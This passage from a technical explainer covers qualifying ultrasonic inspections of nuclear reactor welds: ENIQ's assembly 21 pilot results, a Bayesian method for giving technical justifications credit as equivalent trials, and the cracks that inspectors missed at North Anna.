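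Eleven of the 17 flaws (flaws 4 to 7 and 9 to 15) were at least 20 by 10 mm, so the detection requirement covered them. Seven of these eleven existed in 2002. The other six of the 17 were only 5 mm high, and ENIQ included them to explore how sensitive the inspection was.

### The first inspection

The inspectors scanned the bare inside surface with several kinds of probe. For the first 20 mm of depth, they used twin probes, in which one crystal transmits and another receives, with beams at 70 degrees to the perpendicular. For depths of 20 to 60 mm, they used single probes at three angles and a tandem pair, in which a second probe picks up sound that has bounced off both the flaw and the far wall. They measured flaw height by time-of-flight diffraction, which times the faint waves that spread from the flaw's tips.

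The inspectors reported all of the 11 flaws except flaw 1, an upright notch 20 mm long and 5 mm high. Its strongest echo reached 47% of the screen height, above the 40% cut-off. However, the procedure counted an echo only if it exceeded the cut-off on three neighbouring scan lines, which were just over 3 mm apart, and the echo from flaw 1 did so on only two. ENIQ still judged that the procedure met the detection requirement, because flaw 1 was only half the height that the inspectors had to find.

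Flaw 14 was a more serious problem, because it was 30 mm long and 15 mm high, well inside the requirement. The inspectors measured its height as 24.4 mm, an error of 9.4 mm against a tolerance of 5 mm. Two signals could have come from its lower tip, one at a depth of 30.3 mm and one at 37.8 mm, and they chose the deeper one to be cautious. The shallower one would have given 16.9 mm, within tolerance. The measured length, 55 mm, was also 25 mm too long, the maximum error allowed. ENIQ concluded that the procedure failed the height requirement, although the other nine heights were all within about 2 mm of the design.

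The results that passed also showed weaknesses. ENIQ noted that several notches gave fairly weak echoes and would have been around the reporting level without an extra 6 decibels (dB) of amplification, which doubles the height of a signal. The inspectors reported nothing from the single 45-degree probe. The single 70-degree probe picked up both of the deeper flaws, but with so much noise around them that the inspectors discarded its data.

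### After the cladding

In 2004 the inspectors scanned the clad block from the outside, through the full thickness of the wall, and found 16 of the 17 flaws. They missed flaw 8, a notch of 20 by 5 mm. In 2005 an inspection from the inside, through the cladding, missed flaws 1, 2 and 3, which were also 20 by 5 mm. So all three inspections detected every flaw that the requirement covered, and every flaw they missed was half the required height.

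The next table gives the results for each flaw and the heights that investigators measured on the flaws themselves. The last column gives the strongest echo that any of the 70-degree twin probes received in 2005. An echo of 0 dB is as strong as the one from the reference hole, and the cut-off was −6 dB, or half that strength.

| Flaw | Designed length × height (mm) | Tilt | Height as made (mm) | Height measured in 2002 (mm) | Found from outside, 2004 | Strongest twin-probe echo from inside, 2005 (dB) |
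|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 × 5 | 0° | 4.8 | Not reported | Yes | −6.2 |
| 2 | 20 × 5 | 0° | 5.0 | Not yet made | Yes | None |
| 3 | 20 × 5 | 10° | 5.0 | Not yet made | Yes | None |
| 4 | 30 × 10 | 10° | 10.0 | Not yet made | Yes | +1.4 |
| 5 | 30 × 10 | 0° | 10.1 | Not yet made | Yes | −1.9 |
| 6 | 60 × 15 | 0° | 14.6 | Not yet made | Yes | −1.3 |
| 7 | 60 × 15 | 20° | 14.6 | Not yet made | Yes | +4.8 |
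| 8 | 20 × 5 | 10° | 5.0 | 5.8 | No | +1.0 |
| 9 | 40 × 10 | 4° | 10.0 | 10.0 | Yes | −0.2 |
| 10 | 40 × 10 | 20° | 9.9 | 9.4 | Yes | +7.9 |
| 11 | 60 × 15 | 10° | 14.6 | 15.5 | Yes | +1.9 |
| 12 | 60 × 15 | 0° | 14.6 | 15.6 | Yes | −2.1 |
| 13 | 20 × 10 | 4° | 10.9 | 11.7 | Yes | +3.7 |
| 14 | 30 × 15 | 4° | Not cut open | 24.4 | Yes | −4.4 |
| 15 | 30 × 15 | 4° | Not cut open | 17.0 | Yes | −4.6 |
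| 16 | 50 × 5 | 4° | 5.4 | 5.3 | Yes | −0.9 |
| 17 | 60 × 5 | 4° | 6.1 | 6.6 | Yes | −6.0 |

Flaws 14 and 15 lay deeper than the range of the twin probes, and the tandem pair gave a better view of them. Its echoes were +4.1 dB from flaw 14 and −5.3 dB from flaw 15, both above the cut-off of −12 dB.

The 16 detections from the outside are weaker evidence than the number suggests, because the inspectors had a drawing of the flaws, as in an open trial, and recorded many false calls from the weld and from the boundary between the cladding and the vessel steel. The first inspection had produced only two false calls. Nobody counted them in 2005, because the aim was to collect as much information as possible about the planted flaws. The study therefore does not show how often inspecting a clad vessel from the inside, as an operator would, produces false calls.

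### The flaws as made

When an inspection result differs from a drawing, either may be wrong. *Defect Assessment and Destructive Examination Report* (ENIQ, 2007) describes how investigators checked the drawing by taking casts of the notches and measuring them under a microscope. The heights were within 0.4 mm of the design. The lengths were within 1 mm, except for flaws 4 and 5, which were 40 mm long instead of 30 mm because the spark-erosion technique needed a flaw four times as long as it was high.

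The casts of flaws 1 and 8 to 12 were made before the cladding was welded on, and the welding may have melted the top edge of each notch. The makers put wedges in the openings to prevent this. Nobody cut these flaws open afterwards, but the investigators estimated a loss of 1 to 1.5 mm from experience with similar components. That matters little for a 15 mm flaw, but flaw 1 would have shrunk from 4.8 mm to between 3.3 and 3.8 mm. The flaw that the 2005 inspection missed was therefore probably smaller than the size given in the table.

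The Czech Nuclear Research Institute at Řež cut out three of the five unfused gaps. Their average heights were greater than designed, by 0.9 mm for flaw 13, 0.35 mm for flaw 16 and 1.1 mm for flaw 17. This makes the ultrasonic measurements look more accurate. The inspectors measured flaw 17 at 6.6 mm, which was 1.6 mm more than its designed height but only 0.5 mm more than its real average height of 6.1 mm.

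The institute also found unintended flaws. A small cavity joined one end of flaw 13, and there were pores and unfused spots around flaw 16. These came from the welding, in part because it was difficult to weld neatly around the inserted plates. Such flaws may explain the two false calls of 2002, which came from the part of the weld that held the inserted plates, and perhaps the misleading signal at flaw 14. But flaw 14 was not one of the three that the institute cut open, so its "true" height of 15 mm is only the design height, and the cause of its sizing error, the worst in the study, has not been confirmed.

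ENIQ considered the flaws close enough to their design for the study's purposes. This seems right for detection, but a comparison that depended on differences of a millimetre would need the measured sizes.

### What geometry predicts, and where it fails

ENIQ published the modelling results in a separate report. A justification usually begins with a simpler kind of prediction, a geometrical argument about which flaws should reflect sound back to the probe, and the measurements alone are enough to test it.

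A beam at 70 degrees to the perpendicular travels through the steel at 20 degrees to the surface. A flaw tilted 20 degrees in the right direction is square to the beam and reflects it straight back, while an upright flaw deflects much of the sound deeper into the wall. Flaws with a 20-degree tilt should therefore give the strongest echoes from one side. From the other side, their echoes should be weaker than those from upright flaws, because the beam meets them 40 degrees from square.

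This fits the results well. Flaw 10, tilted at 20 degrees, gave the strongest echo in the block, +7.9 dB. The same probe received −7.7 dB from the opposite side, about a sixth of the strength and below the cut-off. Flaw 7 showed the same pattern, with +4.8 dB from one side and −10.4 dB from the other. Three of the four flaws tilted at 10 degrees gave between +1.0 and +1.9 dB, and every upright flaw gave an echo below 0 dB.

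In one pair of flaws, tilt even affected the echo more than size did. Flaw 12, which was upright and 60 by 15 mm, gave a weaker echo than flaw 8, which was tilted and only 20 by 5 mm, so the smaller flaw was easier to find. Tilt had the opposite effect in the pipe example, where it weakened the echo by spoiling the right-angled corner at the far wall. Here the probe is on the same side as the crack, so there is no such corner to strengthen the echo.

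Flaw 3 does not fit this pattern. It had the same length, height, tilt and skew as flaw 8, so by the same argument it should have given about the same echo. The inspection from the inside received +1.0 dB from flaw 8 and nothing from flaw 3. The two flaws differed in position. Flaw 8 began underneath the cladding, about 8 mm down, while flaw 3 was open at the surface and, at 5 mm deep, must have lain entirely within the cladding. An argument based on angles alone cannot account for this difference, and a model would have to include the cladding to predict the echoes correctly.

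### Validating a model

All 11 required flaws were detected, but some by only a small margin. In the pipe example, an echo twice as strong as the cut-off counted as a comfortable margin. Four of the 11 flaws (5, 6, 9 and 12) fell short of that in 2005. The weakest echo, from flaw 12, was 3.9 dB above the cut-off, or about 1.6 times as strong. A model that overstates an echo by 4 dB can predict that inspectors will detect a flaw like this one when they will actually miss it.

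Errors of that size are easy to make. The inspectors found that signals from the weld metal and the calibration block differed by 4 to 6 dB, so they added 6 dB of amplification. The procedure also called for a correction for the cladding. In 2002 ENIQ expected this figure to come from parametric studies, but in 2005 the inspectors still did not have it. They also had no clad calibration block on which to measure it, so they recorded the data at several levels of amplification.

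The tandem results suggest that the cladding can greatly affect detection. On bare steel, ENIQ credited the tandem pair with detecting nine of the 11 flaws then in the block. Through the cladding, and with a slightly stricter cut-off, the pair detected only four of the same 11. It still found both flaws in its intended depth range, so the procedure did not fail. But a model that agreed with the 2002 measurements could have been badly wrong about the 2005 ones.

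ENIQ's Recommended Practice 6, first issued in December 1999, gives guidance on this. The second issue, by ENIQ (2011), covers the available types of model, their constraints and validation, and user training. As Foucher, Toullelan and Raillon (2018) quote it, validation typically means comparing a model's predictions with experimental results. They add that the experiments need care too, because the inspection system itself introduces variation. Their paper concerns CIVA, the simulation software used in the second pilot study. They have an interest in the software's acceptance because they work for its vendor and for the French research organisation CEA.

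The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) was more reserved. Its *Evaluation of the simulation software CIVA for qualification purpose* (2017) concluded that CIVA could not at that time simulate a complete inspection or validate a procedure. One reason is that if a user simulates the noise from the metal but leaves out the weakening of the sound as it travels through, the flaw will stand out more clearly than it would in reality. SSM accepted that simulation could be useful in qualification, depending on its purpose and extent, provided that the people who run it and the people who judge the results know the software very well.

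Agreement in a simple case may also not extend to curved surfaces. *Multiskip cylindrical*, a validation page from CIVA's vendor, Extende, compares predicted and measured echoes from a notch after the sound has bounced repeatedly between the walls. The predictions agreed well with measurement in a flat specimen but differed significantly in a cylindrical one. In the pilot study, curvature caused location errors even without a model. The procedure did not allow for the nozzle's curvature when locating tandem echoes, so some of them appeared to come from outside the inspected area.

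The claim that a model is "validated" is therefore incomplete without a list of the conditions it was validated for. For assembly 21, these would have to include the cladding, the curvature, the weld noise and the range of tilts. Comparing echo strengths, rather than only hits and misses, also helps. The inspectors made this possible in 2005 by recording signals below the cut-off for ENIQ to compare with the model. The echo from flaw 1, for example, was only 0.2 dB too weak to count as a detection. A model that predicted −5.9 dB would have been very accurate, but its prediction would have been counted as wrong if only hits and misses were compared.

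The justification existed as a draft in 2002, but the published version dates from December 2005, three months after the last inspection. A prediction is a much better test of a model if the author finalizes it before seeing the measurements. Otherwise the author may adjust the model, perhaps unintentionally, to fit them. The dates do not show that anyone did this, but they do not rule it out.

### The limits of one test block

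Detecting 11 out of 11 flaws would show with 95% confidence only that the detection rate was at least 76%, even if the flaws were independent and alike. These flaws were neither independent nor alike, and the inspectors knew where to look. Assembly 21 is more useful as a test of the reasoning that is supposed to justify the higher rate the operator needs.

The study covers a narrow range of conditions. All the flaws were smooth and ran along the weld. The sharp tips of the notches opened at angles of 11 to 16 degrees, much wider than the tip of a real fatigue crack, and none of the flaws was branched or squeezed shut by stress. There was only one weld, and the makers used only one cladding process, laying down two layers and then grinding the surface by hand. If this cladding happened to let sound through unusually well, nothing in the study would reveal it.

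Success on ferritic steel also does not answer the question the first pilot study left open. ENIQ moved to ferritic steel because the models could handle it. For austenitic welds, which are the hardest to qualify without test pieces, the second study provides a way to check a justification but no evidence that one would pass.

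## Putting a number on the strength of a technical justification

The evidence on the inspection of assembly 21 consists of the 11 required flaws that the inspectors detected and a written argument about the flaws that were not manufactured for the test. ENIQ's methodology gives no rule for weighing one against the other. One expert might think a good argument is worth five more detected flaws and another might think it is worth fifty, but the certificate could look the same in both cases.

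In *Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the European Methodology* (2005), Luca Gandossi of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Kaisa Simola of VTT, the Finnish research centre, proposed treating the technical justification as if it were a number of extra trials and combining these with the real ones.

### Why inspection planners want a number

In risk-informed inspection, an operator decides where and how often to inspect according to the risk from each component, which is the probability that it fails multiplied by the consequences. Inspection affects only the probability. Shepherd, Gandossi and Simola (2009), in *Link Between Risk-Informed In-Service Inspection and Inspection Qualification*, published as ENIQ Report 36, measure the benefit as a percentage:

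R = 100 × (1 − F₁/F₀)

Here R is the risk reduction, F₀ is the probability of failure without inspection and F₁ is the probability with it. The planner needs a detection rate to calculate F₁ and cannot get one from a statement that there is "high confidence" in the inspection.

With a detection rate, the planner can compare inspection options. Shepherd and colleagues modelled stress-corrosion cracks in a stainless steel pipe weld, where the chance of a rupture without inspection averaged 37 in a million per year. Inspecting every 10 years and finding 90% of cracks deeper than a fifth of the wall reduced this to 2.3 in a million. Inspecting every 8 years and finding only 80% of them reduced it to 2.4 in a million. But in their example of cracks caused by changing temperatures, inspecting every 10 years reduced the risk by only 12%, whether the detection rate was 65% or 90%, because most of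 the dangerous cracks grew through the wall between inspections.

### From scores to a probability

*A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* (Gandossi and Simola, 2007) explains the calculation in detail. It uses Bayesian statistics, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, and new evidence changes that belief according to a fixed rule. The unknown quantity is p, the probability of detection for the specified flaws.

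The assessors start from a uniform prior, under which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. They know more than this, but Gandossi and Simola want all of that knowledge to enter through the justification. Otherwise an expert who remembers an earlier trial could count it once in the prior and again when reading about it in the justification.

The assessors then divide the justification into parts, such as modelling, experiments and parametric studies. They give each part a weight w, which is its share of the total evidence, so the weights add up to 1. They also give each part a score s between 0 and 1 for how well it supports the claim that the inspection will detect every specified flaw. A score of 0.95 means that, on this evidence, the inspection might miss about one flaw in 20. The whole justification's score S is the sum of w × s over all the parts.

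Next, the assessors decide how many real trials the justification should count as. If this number is n, the justification counts as h = S × n hits and n − h misses. The assessors should reduce n if evidence is missing, and reduce S if there is evidence that the inspection would miss certain flaws.

A Beta distribution represents the assessors' belief about p. It has two parameters, α and β, and the relative likelihood of each value of p is proportional to

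p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

The uniform prior has α = 1 and β = 1. Each hit adds 1 to α and each miss adds 1 to β. After the justification and N real trials with H hits, the parameters are therefore

α = 1 + h + H

β = 1 + (n − h) + (N − H)

The addition follows from Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed results. For H hits and N − H misses, that probability is proportional to p^H × (1 − p)^(N−H), so the exponents add to those in the prior, and the order of the evidence makes no difference. The average value of p after all the evidence is α/(α + β).

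In one of Gandossi and Simola's examples, a justification has three parts with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and scores of 1, 0.95 and 1, for a total score of 0.975. If the assessors think it is worth 20 trials, it counts as 19.5 hits and 0.5 misses. Ten hits in ten real trials then give α = 30.5 and β = 1.5, and an average detection rate of 95.3%.

### An illustration with ten trials

As a hypothetical example, an inspection detects ten flaws out of ten. With no misses, β stays at 1 and the probability that p exceeds 90% is 1 − 0.9^α. Without a justification, α is 11 and the probability is 69%. If the assessors credit the justification with 20 further hits, α is 31 and the probability is 96%.

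| Real trials | Credit for the justification | α | β | Probability that detection exceeds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hits in 10 | None | 11 | 1 | 69% |
| 10 hits in 10 | 20 hits in 20 | 31 | 1 | 96% |
| 10 hits in 10 | 19 hits in 20 | 30 | 2 | 83% |
| 10 hits in 10 | 18 hits in 20 | 29 | 3 | 61% |
| 27 hits in 27 | None | 28 | 1 | 94.8% |
| 28 hits in 28 | None | 29 | 1 | 95.3% |

Without the justification, it takes 28 straight hits to exceed 95%. (The earlier calculation required 29; the uniform prior has the same effect here as one extra hit.) With the credit, the operator therefore needs at least 18 fewer test flaws.

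If the credit given to the justification was unwarranted, the ten trials support only the 69% figure. An inspection that finds 80% of flaws has an 11% chance of getting ten out of ten, which would be enough to pass with the credit, but only a 0.2% chance of getting 28 out of 28. The credit also reduces the effect of a miss. With nine hits in ten trials, the probability that detection exceeds 90% is 30% without the credit and 83% with it.

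In the row with 18 hits in 20, adding a fairly favourable justification lowers the probability from 69% to 61%, which looks odd. Gandossi and Simola found the same effect in an example where the justification was worth 30 trials and scored 0.915. The inspection then needed 45 hits in 45 trials to show a 90% detection rate with 95% confidence, compared with 28 in 28 without a justification. They argue that the model is sound and the problem is what people mean by "high confidence"; an argument that the inspection will miss about one flaw in 12 is poor support for a claim that it misses fewer than one in ten.

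They also suggest getting around this by counting the justification as hits only, as in the illustration's 96%. They reason that because people have spent resources on the document, it should have some positive value unless it reveals an inherent limitation of the inspection. This is not very convincing, because the resources spent on an argument are a poor guide to whether it is right. Under this rule, a justification that admits small weaknesses can also lose only part of its credit, even if those weaknesses should lower the expected detection rate.

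### The trial qualification board

Shepherd and colleagues tested the method on a trial qualification board of four experienced specialists. J. Whittle, a consultant, chaired it, and the other members were R. Booler of Serco Assurance, H. Söderstrand of the Swedish qualification body SQC, and B. Dikstra of the engineering company Doosan Babcock. All four had a day of training in probability and in the common biases of expert judgement. The method's three developers acted as facilitators.

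The first pilot, in August 2007, lasted just under three days. The board assessed two versions of a real justification for inspecting a repaired weld in a large vessel. The versions were identical except that the echoes in one were 4 dB stronger, or about 1.6 times as strong, with some wording changed to match.

Before using the formula, each of the four members estimated a detection rate that they were 95% confident the automated inspection would exceed. For the version with weaker echoes, two members said 80% and two said 90%. For the other version, all four said 90%.

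For the Bayesian calculation, the board credited the justification with 21 equivalent trials and added six real detections out of six. The results were 80% to 87% for the weaker echoes and 84% to 87.5% for the stronger ones. Shepherd and colleagues considered this reasonably consistent with the direct estimates. However, all four members used the same figure of 21, which removed one possible source of disagreement. Stronger echoes also changed the results very little, partly because the board counted every detection as one hit however far the echo exceeded the cut-off.

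In the second pilot, the board assessed an example justification for automated inspection of a 36 mm thick weld. This time each member chose the number of equivalent trials, and the results varied much more. The percentages below are detection rates that the inspection should exceed with 95% confidence.

| Board member | Direct estimate | Equivalent trials credited | Bayesian result with own credit | Bayesian result with 25 trials for everyone |
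|---|---|---|---|---|
| Söderstrand | 80% | 65 | 90% | 83% |
| Dikstra | 80% | 100 | 79% | 70% |
| Whittle | 90% | 25 | 75% | 75% |
| Booler | 90% | 15 | 78% | 85% |

The members credited the same document with anywhere from 15 to 100 trials. When everyone was given 25 trials, the results still spanned 15 percentage points. When asked directly, Whittle was 95% confident that the rate was at least 90%, but his own weights, score and credit produced 75%. The members thought most of the variation came from different interpretations of "weight" and "score", and that they disagreed little about the inspection.

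Differences like these could change an inspection schedule. Shepherd and colleagues calculated failure rates for a weld of the same thickness, with a target of reducing the risk by about 99%. Inspecting every 8 years would meet that target at a detection rate of 90%, but the operator would have to inspect every 5 years if the rate were 75%.

Shepherd and colleagues concluded that the project had met its main objectives, but the Bayesian method needed clearer guidance and more pilots. Both pilots used ferritic steel, and the researchers thought austenitic welds might raise further problems. The method also ignores false calls and sizing errors. Above all, the pilots only compared experts' opinions with other opinions from the same experts. Nobody measured the true detection rate, so we don't know whether 75% or 90% was closer. Booler suggested testing the method on a simple procedure by calculating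 a detection rate from its justification, then running enough trials to check that rate.

### Where the credit comes from

The board members reached their numbers in different ways. Dikstra was sure a good justification was worth more than 10 trials but doubted it was worth more than 100. Söderstrand imagined the trial he would design, with six or seven flaws for each important condition. Whittle started from the 14 flaws whose results were in the document and raised this to 25 because the rest of the argument had influenced the choice of those flaws.

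Booler worked backwards from the detection rate he already believed in. It would take about 50 successful trials to support that rate, and he reduced this number to 15 because the document said too little about rough cracks. Working backwards makes the calculation partly circular, since the credit depends on the answer it is supposed to produce. Dikstra worried about choosing a figure because it gave the desired answer, but Booler saw no alternative.

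Dikstra proposed a better basis, the margin between the predicted echo and the reporting cut-off. If the uncertainty in setting the cut-off would cause one miss in 50, say, the justification might be worth about 50 trials. Blind trials of manual ultrasonic inspection provide some data for this kind of argument. Inspectors detected 7 of 21 flaws when the signal was 5 to 7.4 dB above the noise, and 24 of 28 when it was 12.5 to 14.9 dB above. But the board found the data of little use for its own cases, where the echoes were strong and misses would more likely come from human error or a rough surface.

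The final guidelines in ENIQ Report 36 tell experts to ask how many representative trials they would want in exchange for giving up the justification. The guidelines also recommend at least two days of training and a panel of at least four, including a facilitator who preferably gives no scores. Gandossi and Simola accept that the numbers remain expert judgement, but they defend the method because it makes experts write that judgement down, where others can question it. This is an advantage over an unexplained "high confidence", although a figure such as 96% can easily look more objective than it is.

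The guidelines also correct a flaw in the scoring, which would otherwise let good scores elsewhere hide a problem such as a probe that can reach only 75% of the weld. Assessors treat such problems as limits and multiply the detection rate by them. In the illustration above, a probe that reached only 95% of the places where flaws might be would reduce the 96% to 81%.

### Trials that are not independent

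The formula assumes that each trial is independent and that the test flaws represent the real ones. Suppose six probes each detect the same six flaws. Counting these detections as 36 hits gives a 98% probability that the detection rate exceeds 90%, while counting them as six hits gives only 52%. The guidelines advise defining a trial so that it represents the real inspection, which will usually mean one flaw per trial. They allow some extra credit when several beams detect the same flaw, but leave the amount to the user.

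Test flaws are also often worst cases, which could make the result too pessimistic. Gandossi and Simola model this by assuming that the other flaws are at least as easy to detect. Under the model's assumptions, 10 detections of the hardest flaws support about as much confidence in detecting the rest as 20 detections of average flaws. The extra confidence is reasonable if the experts have correctly identified the hardest flaws, though Gandossi and Simola add that stress and fatigue during real inspections may cancel some of it.

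The imaginary trials in the justification are even less independent, because one wrong assumption in a model can invalidate all 20 equivalent hits, whereas 20 real cracks can differ in ways that nobody planned. Gandossi and Simola acknowledge that the imaginary trials are "clearly not independent".

### One error in both the argument and the trials

In the earlier pipe example, the writer might wrongly argue that a tightly closed crack reflects sound as well as an open one. The justification would then get credit for covering closed cracks, and the specimen makers, relying on the same argument, would make only open ones. If a fifth of the cracks in service are closed and the inspection misses all of them, its detection rate can't be higher than 80%. But the trial could still produce ten hits out of ten, and the formula would then give a 96% probability that the rate exceeds 90%.

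Without the justification's credit, the result would fall to 69%, which is still much too high, and testing another hundred open cracks would push it close to 100%. The formula treats the justification and the trials as separate evidence, but here the same mistake affects both.

Gandossi and Simola raise this objection themselves. They say that a conceptual error in the justification could lead to the wrong choice of test flaws, and that the model would then count the error twice. They reply that users must keep this in mind and are responsible for the final decision, but this doesn't change the calculation. It would help if people who had not relied on the justification chose some of the test flaws. Assessors could also report the result with and without the credit, so that a planner who sees "69% or 96%" knows how much the result depends on the justification.

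### Use since the pilots

Shepherd and colleagues recommended trying the method alongside formal qualifications at real plants, and hoped that improved guidelines might become an official ENIQ document. ENIQ published their work as a technical report, a type of document that does not represent the network's position. The three developers also described the method in a journal article, *Application of a Bayesian model for the quantification of the European methodology*. The article had ten citations on VTT's research portal.

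There is little sign that qualification bodies have adopted the method, and it is unclear whether any has issued a certificate based on it. It may be more useful for examining an argument than for calculating a detection rate. Booler and Söderstrand said that, even with its problems unresolved, the exercise had made them look more critically at technical justifications and their hidden assumptions.

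## North Anna, Doel and Tihange: what reactor inspections missed or were not designed to find

Inspectors at American nuclear plants have to pass a blind test, which avoids much of the argument about how many trials a technical justification is worth. Inspectors at North Anna, a plant in Virginia, still missed five cracks in one weld, which came to light in 2012. In the same year, inspectors at Doel and Tihange in Belgium looked for one kind of crack in two reactor vessels and found thousands of flaws of another kind, which their procedure had not been qualified to measure.

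### Qualification by blind test

Appendix VIII of ASME's Section XI requires a performance demonstration. Inspectors apply a written procedure in a blind trial, and they pass if they find enough flaws without too many false calls. The appendix has separate supplements for different components, and Supplement 10 covers dissimilar metal welds, such as those joining a carbon steel nozzle to a stainless steel pipe.

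*Evaluation of Manual Ultrasonic Examinations Applied to Detect Flaws* (Anderson, Diaz and Doctor, 2012) describes some of the rules. A Supplement 10 test set must contain at least ten flaws, and the test pieces must be large enough to keep stray echoes from confusing the results. An operator who changes an essential variable (the American term for an essential parameter) must requalify the procedure on at least one full set of flaws of the kind used to test inspectors.

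As an illustration, suppose such a test has ten flaws and 20 flaw-free lengths, and passing requires finding at least eight flaws with at most three false calls. An inspector whose true detection rate is 90% would pass the detection part 93% of the time, compared with 68% for a rate of 80% and 38% for a rate of 70%. The test would remove many poor inspectors, but finding eight of the ten flaws shows, with 95% confidence, only that an inspector's detection rate is at least about 49%. The limit on false calls deters guessing, because someone who reported flaws in half the lengths at random would have a 5% chance of finding at least eight flaws but only about one chance in 780 of making three or fewer false calls.

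The code also limits the root mean square error in sizing to 19 mm for length and 3.2 mm for depth (Meyer and Heasler 2017, *Results of Blind Testing*). This error is the square root of the average of an inspector's squared errors, so an inspector can pass despite one large error if the others are small. The ten flaw heights that inspectors measured on ENIQ's assembly 21 in 2002 have a root mean square error of about 3.15 mm against the design, just within the code's limit. ENIQ still failed the inspection because it overstated the height of one flaw by 9.4 mm.

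The main argument for blind testing is that results varied between teams in PISC II and later trials. After its earlier round robin on dissimilar metal welds, the NRC concluded that some form of strict qualification, such as performance demonstration, was needed.

American plants share the cost of test pieces through the Performance Demonstration Initiative, run by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body. The blind test sets for dissimilar metal welds contain only shapes found at many plants. A plant with an unusual weld has to supply its own test piece (a site-specific mock-up), and someone has to argue that the blind test results apply to that weld. So the American system also depends on technical justifications, but only for welds its test pieces do not cover.

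### Five cracks at North Anna

One such weld at North Anna Unit 1 joined a steam generator nozzle to the pipe that carries hot water from the reactor. The outside of the weld sloped at about 11 degrees, because the wall thickened from 83 mm on the pipe side to 121 mm at the edge of the weld. No test piece in the blind sets had this much taper. North Anna 1 was also the only pressurised water reactor in the United States with welds of this nickel alloy between its steam generator nozzles and main pipes, according to a contractor's announcement carried by POWER (2012).

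Dominion, the plant's owner, was about to reinforce the welds with overlays, thick bands of new weld metal around the outside. Inspectors had examined the weld by hand from the outside and missed the cracks. When workers then machined the outer surface to prepare it for the overlay, water from the reactor circuit leaked through two cracks. An event notice reposted in Sortir du nucléaire's *Etats-Unis : North Anna : Défauts du système de refroidissement du réacteur* (2012) dates the discovery to 24 March 2012. Further ultrasonic tests found five stress-corrosion cracks in all, running along the pipe's axis, across the weld.

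The inspectors who missed the cracks had watched the signals in real time and kept essentially no data, so Anderson and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory could not tell whether the probe had received no clear echo or the inspectors had overlooked one. The later tests may have been easier than the original inspection, because machining had removed the taper and shortened the path of the sound. Machining may also have changed the stresses in the weld and made the cracks more detectable.

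The probe itself was cause for concern. Its designers intended the sound to strike the inner surface at 40 degrees, but a computer model built from the manufacturer's specifications put the angle at about 30 degrees. At that angle, the sound had to travel 148 mm to the inner surface, where these cracks start. The beam was strongest at 44 mm and had fallen by 12 dB, to a quarter of its peak strength, by the time it reached the inner surface.

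The real beam was probably even weaker, because the model treated the weld as uniform metal and ignored its coarse grains. However, the laboratory had not checked the model against measurements of the actual beam, so Anderson and colleagues also tried the plant's probes on its mock-ups.

### The justification for the tapered weld

EPRI had helped Dominion write a technical justification in 2009 for extending the blind-tested procedure to the tapered weld. They wrote that new probe angles would compensate for the taper, but included no calculation or model to support this, and did not show that a probe of that size and frequency would send enough sound to the inner surface. ENIQ uses technical justifications to present this kind of physical reasoning. Without it, there was little basis for applying the blind test results to the weld at North Anna.

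The practical evidence was also limited. Dominion's two mock-ups contained eight cracks, although Supplement 10 requires at least ten. Only three of the eight ran in the same direction as the cracks that the inspectors later missed. The justification treated two of those three as outside the permitted range and included them "for information only", which left one relevant crack. In a blind trial, one detection out of one would have supported, with 95% confidence, only a detection rate of at least 5%, and this trial did not support even that because it was open.

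According to the justification, every crack gave an echo at least twice as strong as the background noise. When two specialists from the laboratory and a colleague from the NRC visited in May 2012, they had to turn the probes carefully to get near that ratio, and the probe that faced the other way gave weaker results. The mock-ups also contained many unintended reflectors close to the cracks. Anderson and colleagues doubted that inspectors could consistently find the cracks without knowing where they were, and expected many to fail a blind test on the same pieces.

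A blind test on the right test piece might therefore have exposed the problem before cracks revealed it. This supports the American approach, although the case is usually described as a failure of qualified inspectors. The inspectors had passed blind tests on other welds, but the justification for applying those results to this weld was poor.

However, it would be wrong to blame the document alone for the misses. The mock-ups may not have resembled the plant's weld closely enough, and an inspector may have missed a visible signal. Even after follow-up laboratory tests, *Final Assessment of Manual Ultrasonic Examinations Applied to Detect Flaws* (Anderson, Diaz and colleagues, 2014) described a range of issues that "may have led" to the misses.

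### Blind trials on similar welds

An international round robin shortly afterwards showed that North Anna had combined several difficult conditions. The NRC set up the Program to Assess the Reliability of Emerging Nondestructive Techniques (PARENT) in 2012 with organisations from Finland, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland. In its main blind trials, 14 commercial teams used 23 procedures to carry out 71 inspections. Meyer and Heasler report three comparisons that bear on the missed cracks:

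- On large pipes, inspection from the inside detected more flaws than inspection from the outside.
- From the outside, teams did better on small pipes than on large ones.
- Cracks that ran around the pipe were easier to find than cracks that ran along it.

North Anna's inspectors worked from the outside of a large pipe that had cracks running along its length. The PARENT trials also gave the teams an easier job than a plant would, because the test blocks had nearly ideal surfaces. The trials' detection rates therefore do not apply directly to a weld like North Anna's, but Meyer and Heasler argue that the differences between conditions should hold in the field.

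Newer phased-array probes, which steer the beam electronically, did better than conventional probes on small pipes inspected from the outside, but about the same on large ones. Teams that used similar techniques could get quite different results, and the trials did not establish how much of the difference came from the equipment and how much from the people.

*PARENT Quick Blind Round-Robin Test Report* (Braatz, Heasler and Meyer, 2014) describes a test in which six teams inspected four blocks. Three blocks each had a stress-corrosion crack grown in a laboratory, and the fourth was blank. Every team found every crack, for 18 detections out of 18. But when investigators cut the blocks open, they found that each "crack" was a cluster of dozens of cracks spread through a volume of metal, which was relatively easy to detect. A single tight crack might have been much harder to detect. The teams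 also tended to underestimate the depth of the two deeper flaws (13.6 and 20.1 mm).

### The American response

After North Anna, an industry group reviewed Dominion's investigation and concluded that the same conditions might exist elsewhere. The group surveyed all 104 operating reactors in the United States and collected data on more than 2,200 dissimilar metal welds. EPRI's *Nondestructive Evaluation Improvement Focus Group Extent of Condition Actions* (2013) sorts the welds by how inspectors examined them and how likely they were to crack.

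The group put 53 welds in its highest-risk category. Inspectors had examined these by hand from the outside, without recording the probe's position along with the signals, and the qualification had relied on a site-specific mock-up. The welds were prone to stress corrosion and had no protection against it. A second category held 93 welds that had similar inspections but either used less vulnerable materials or already had some protection. Where data were missing, the group assumed the worse case, so some of these welds may not have belonged in either category.

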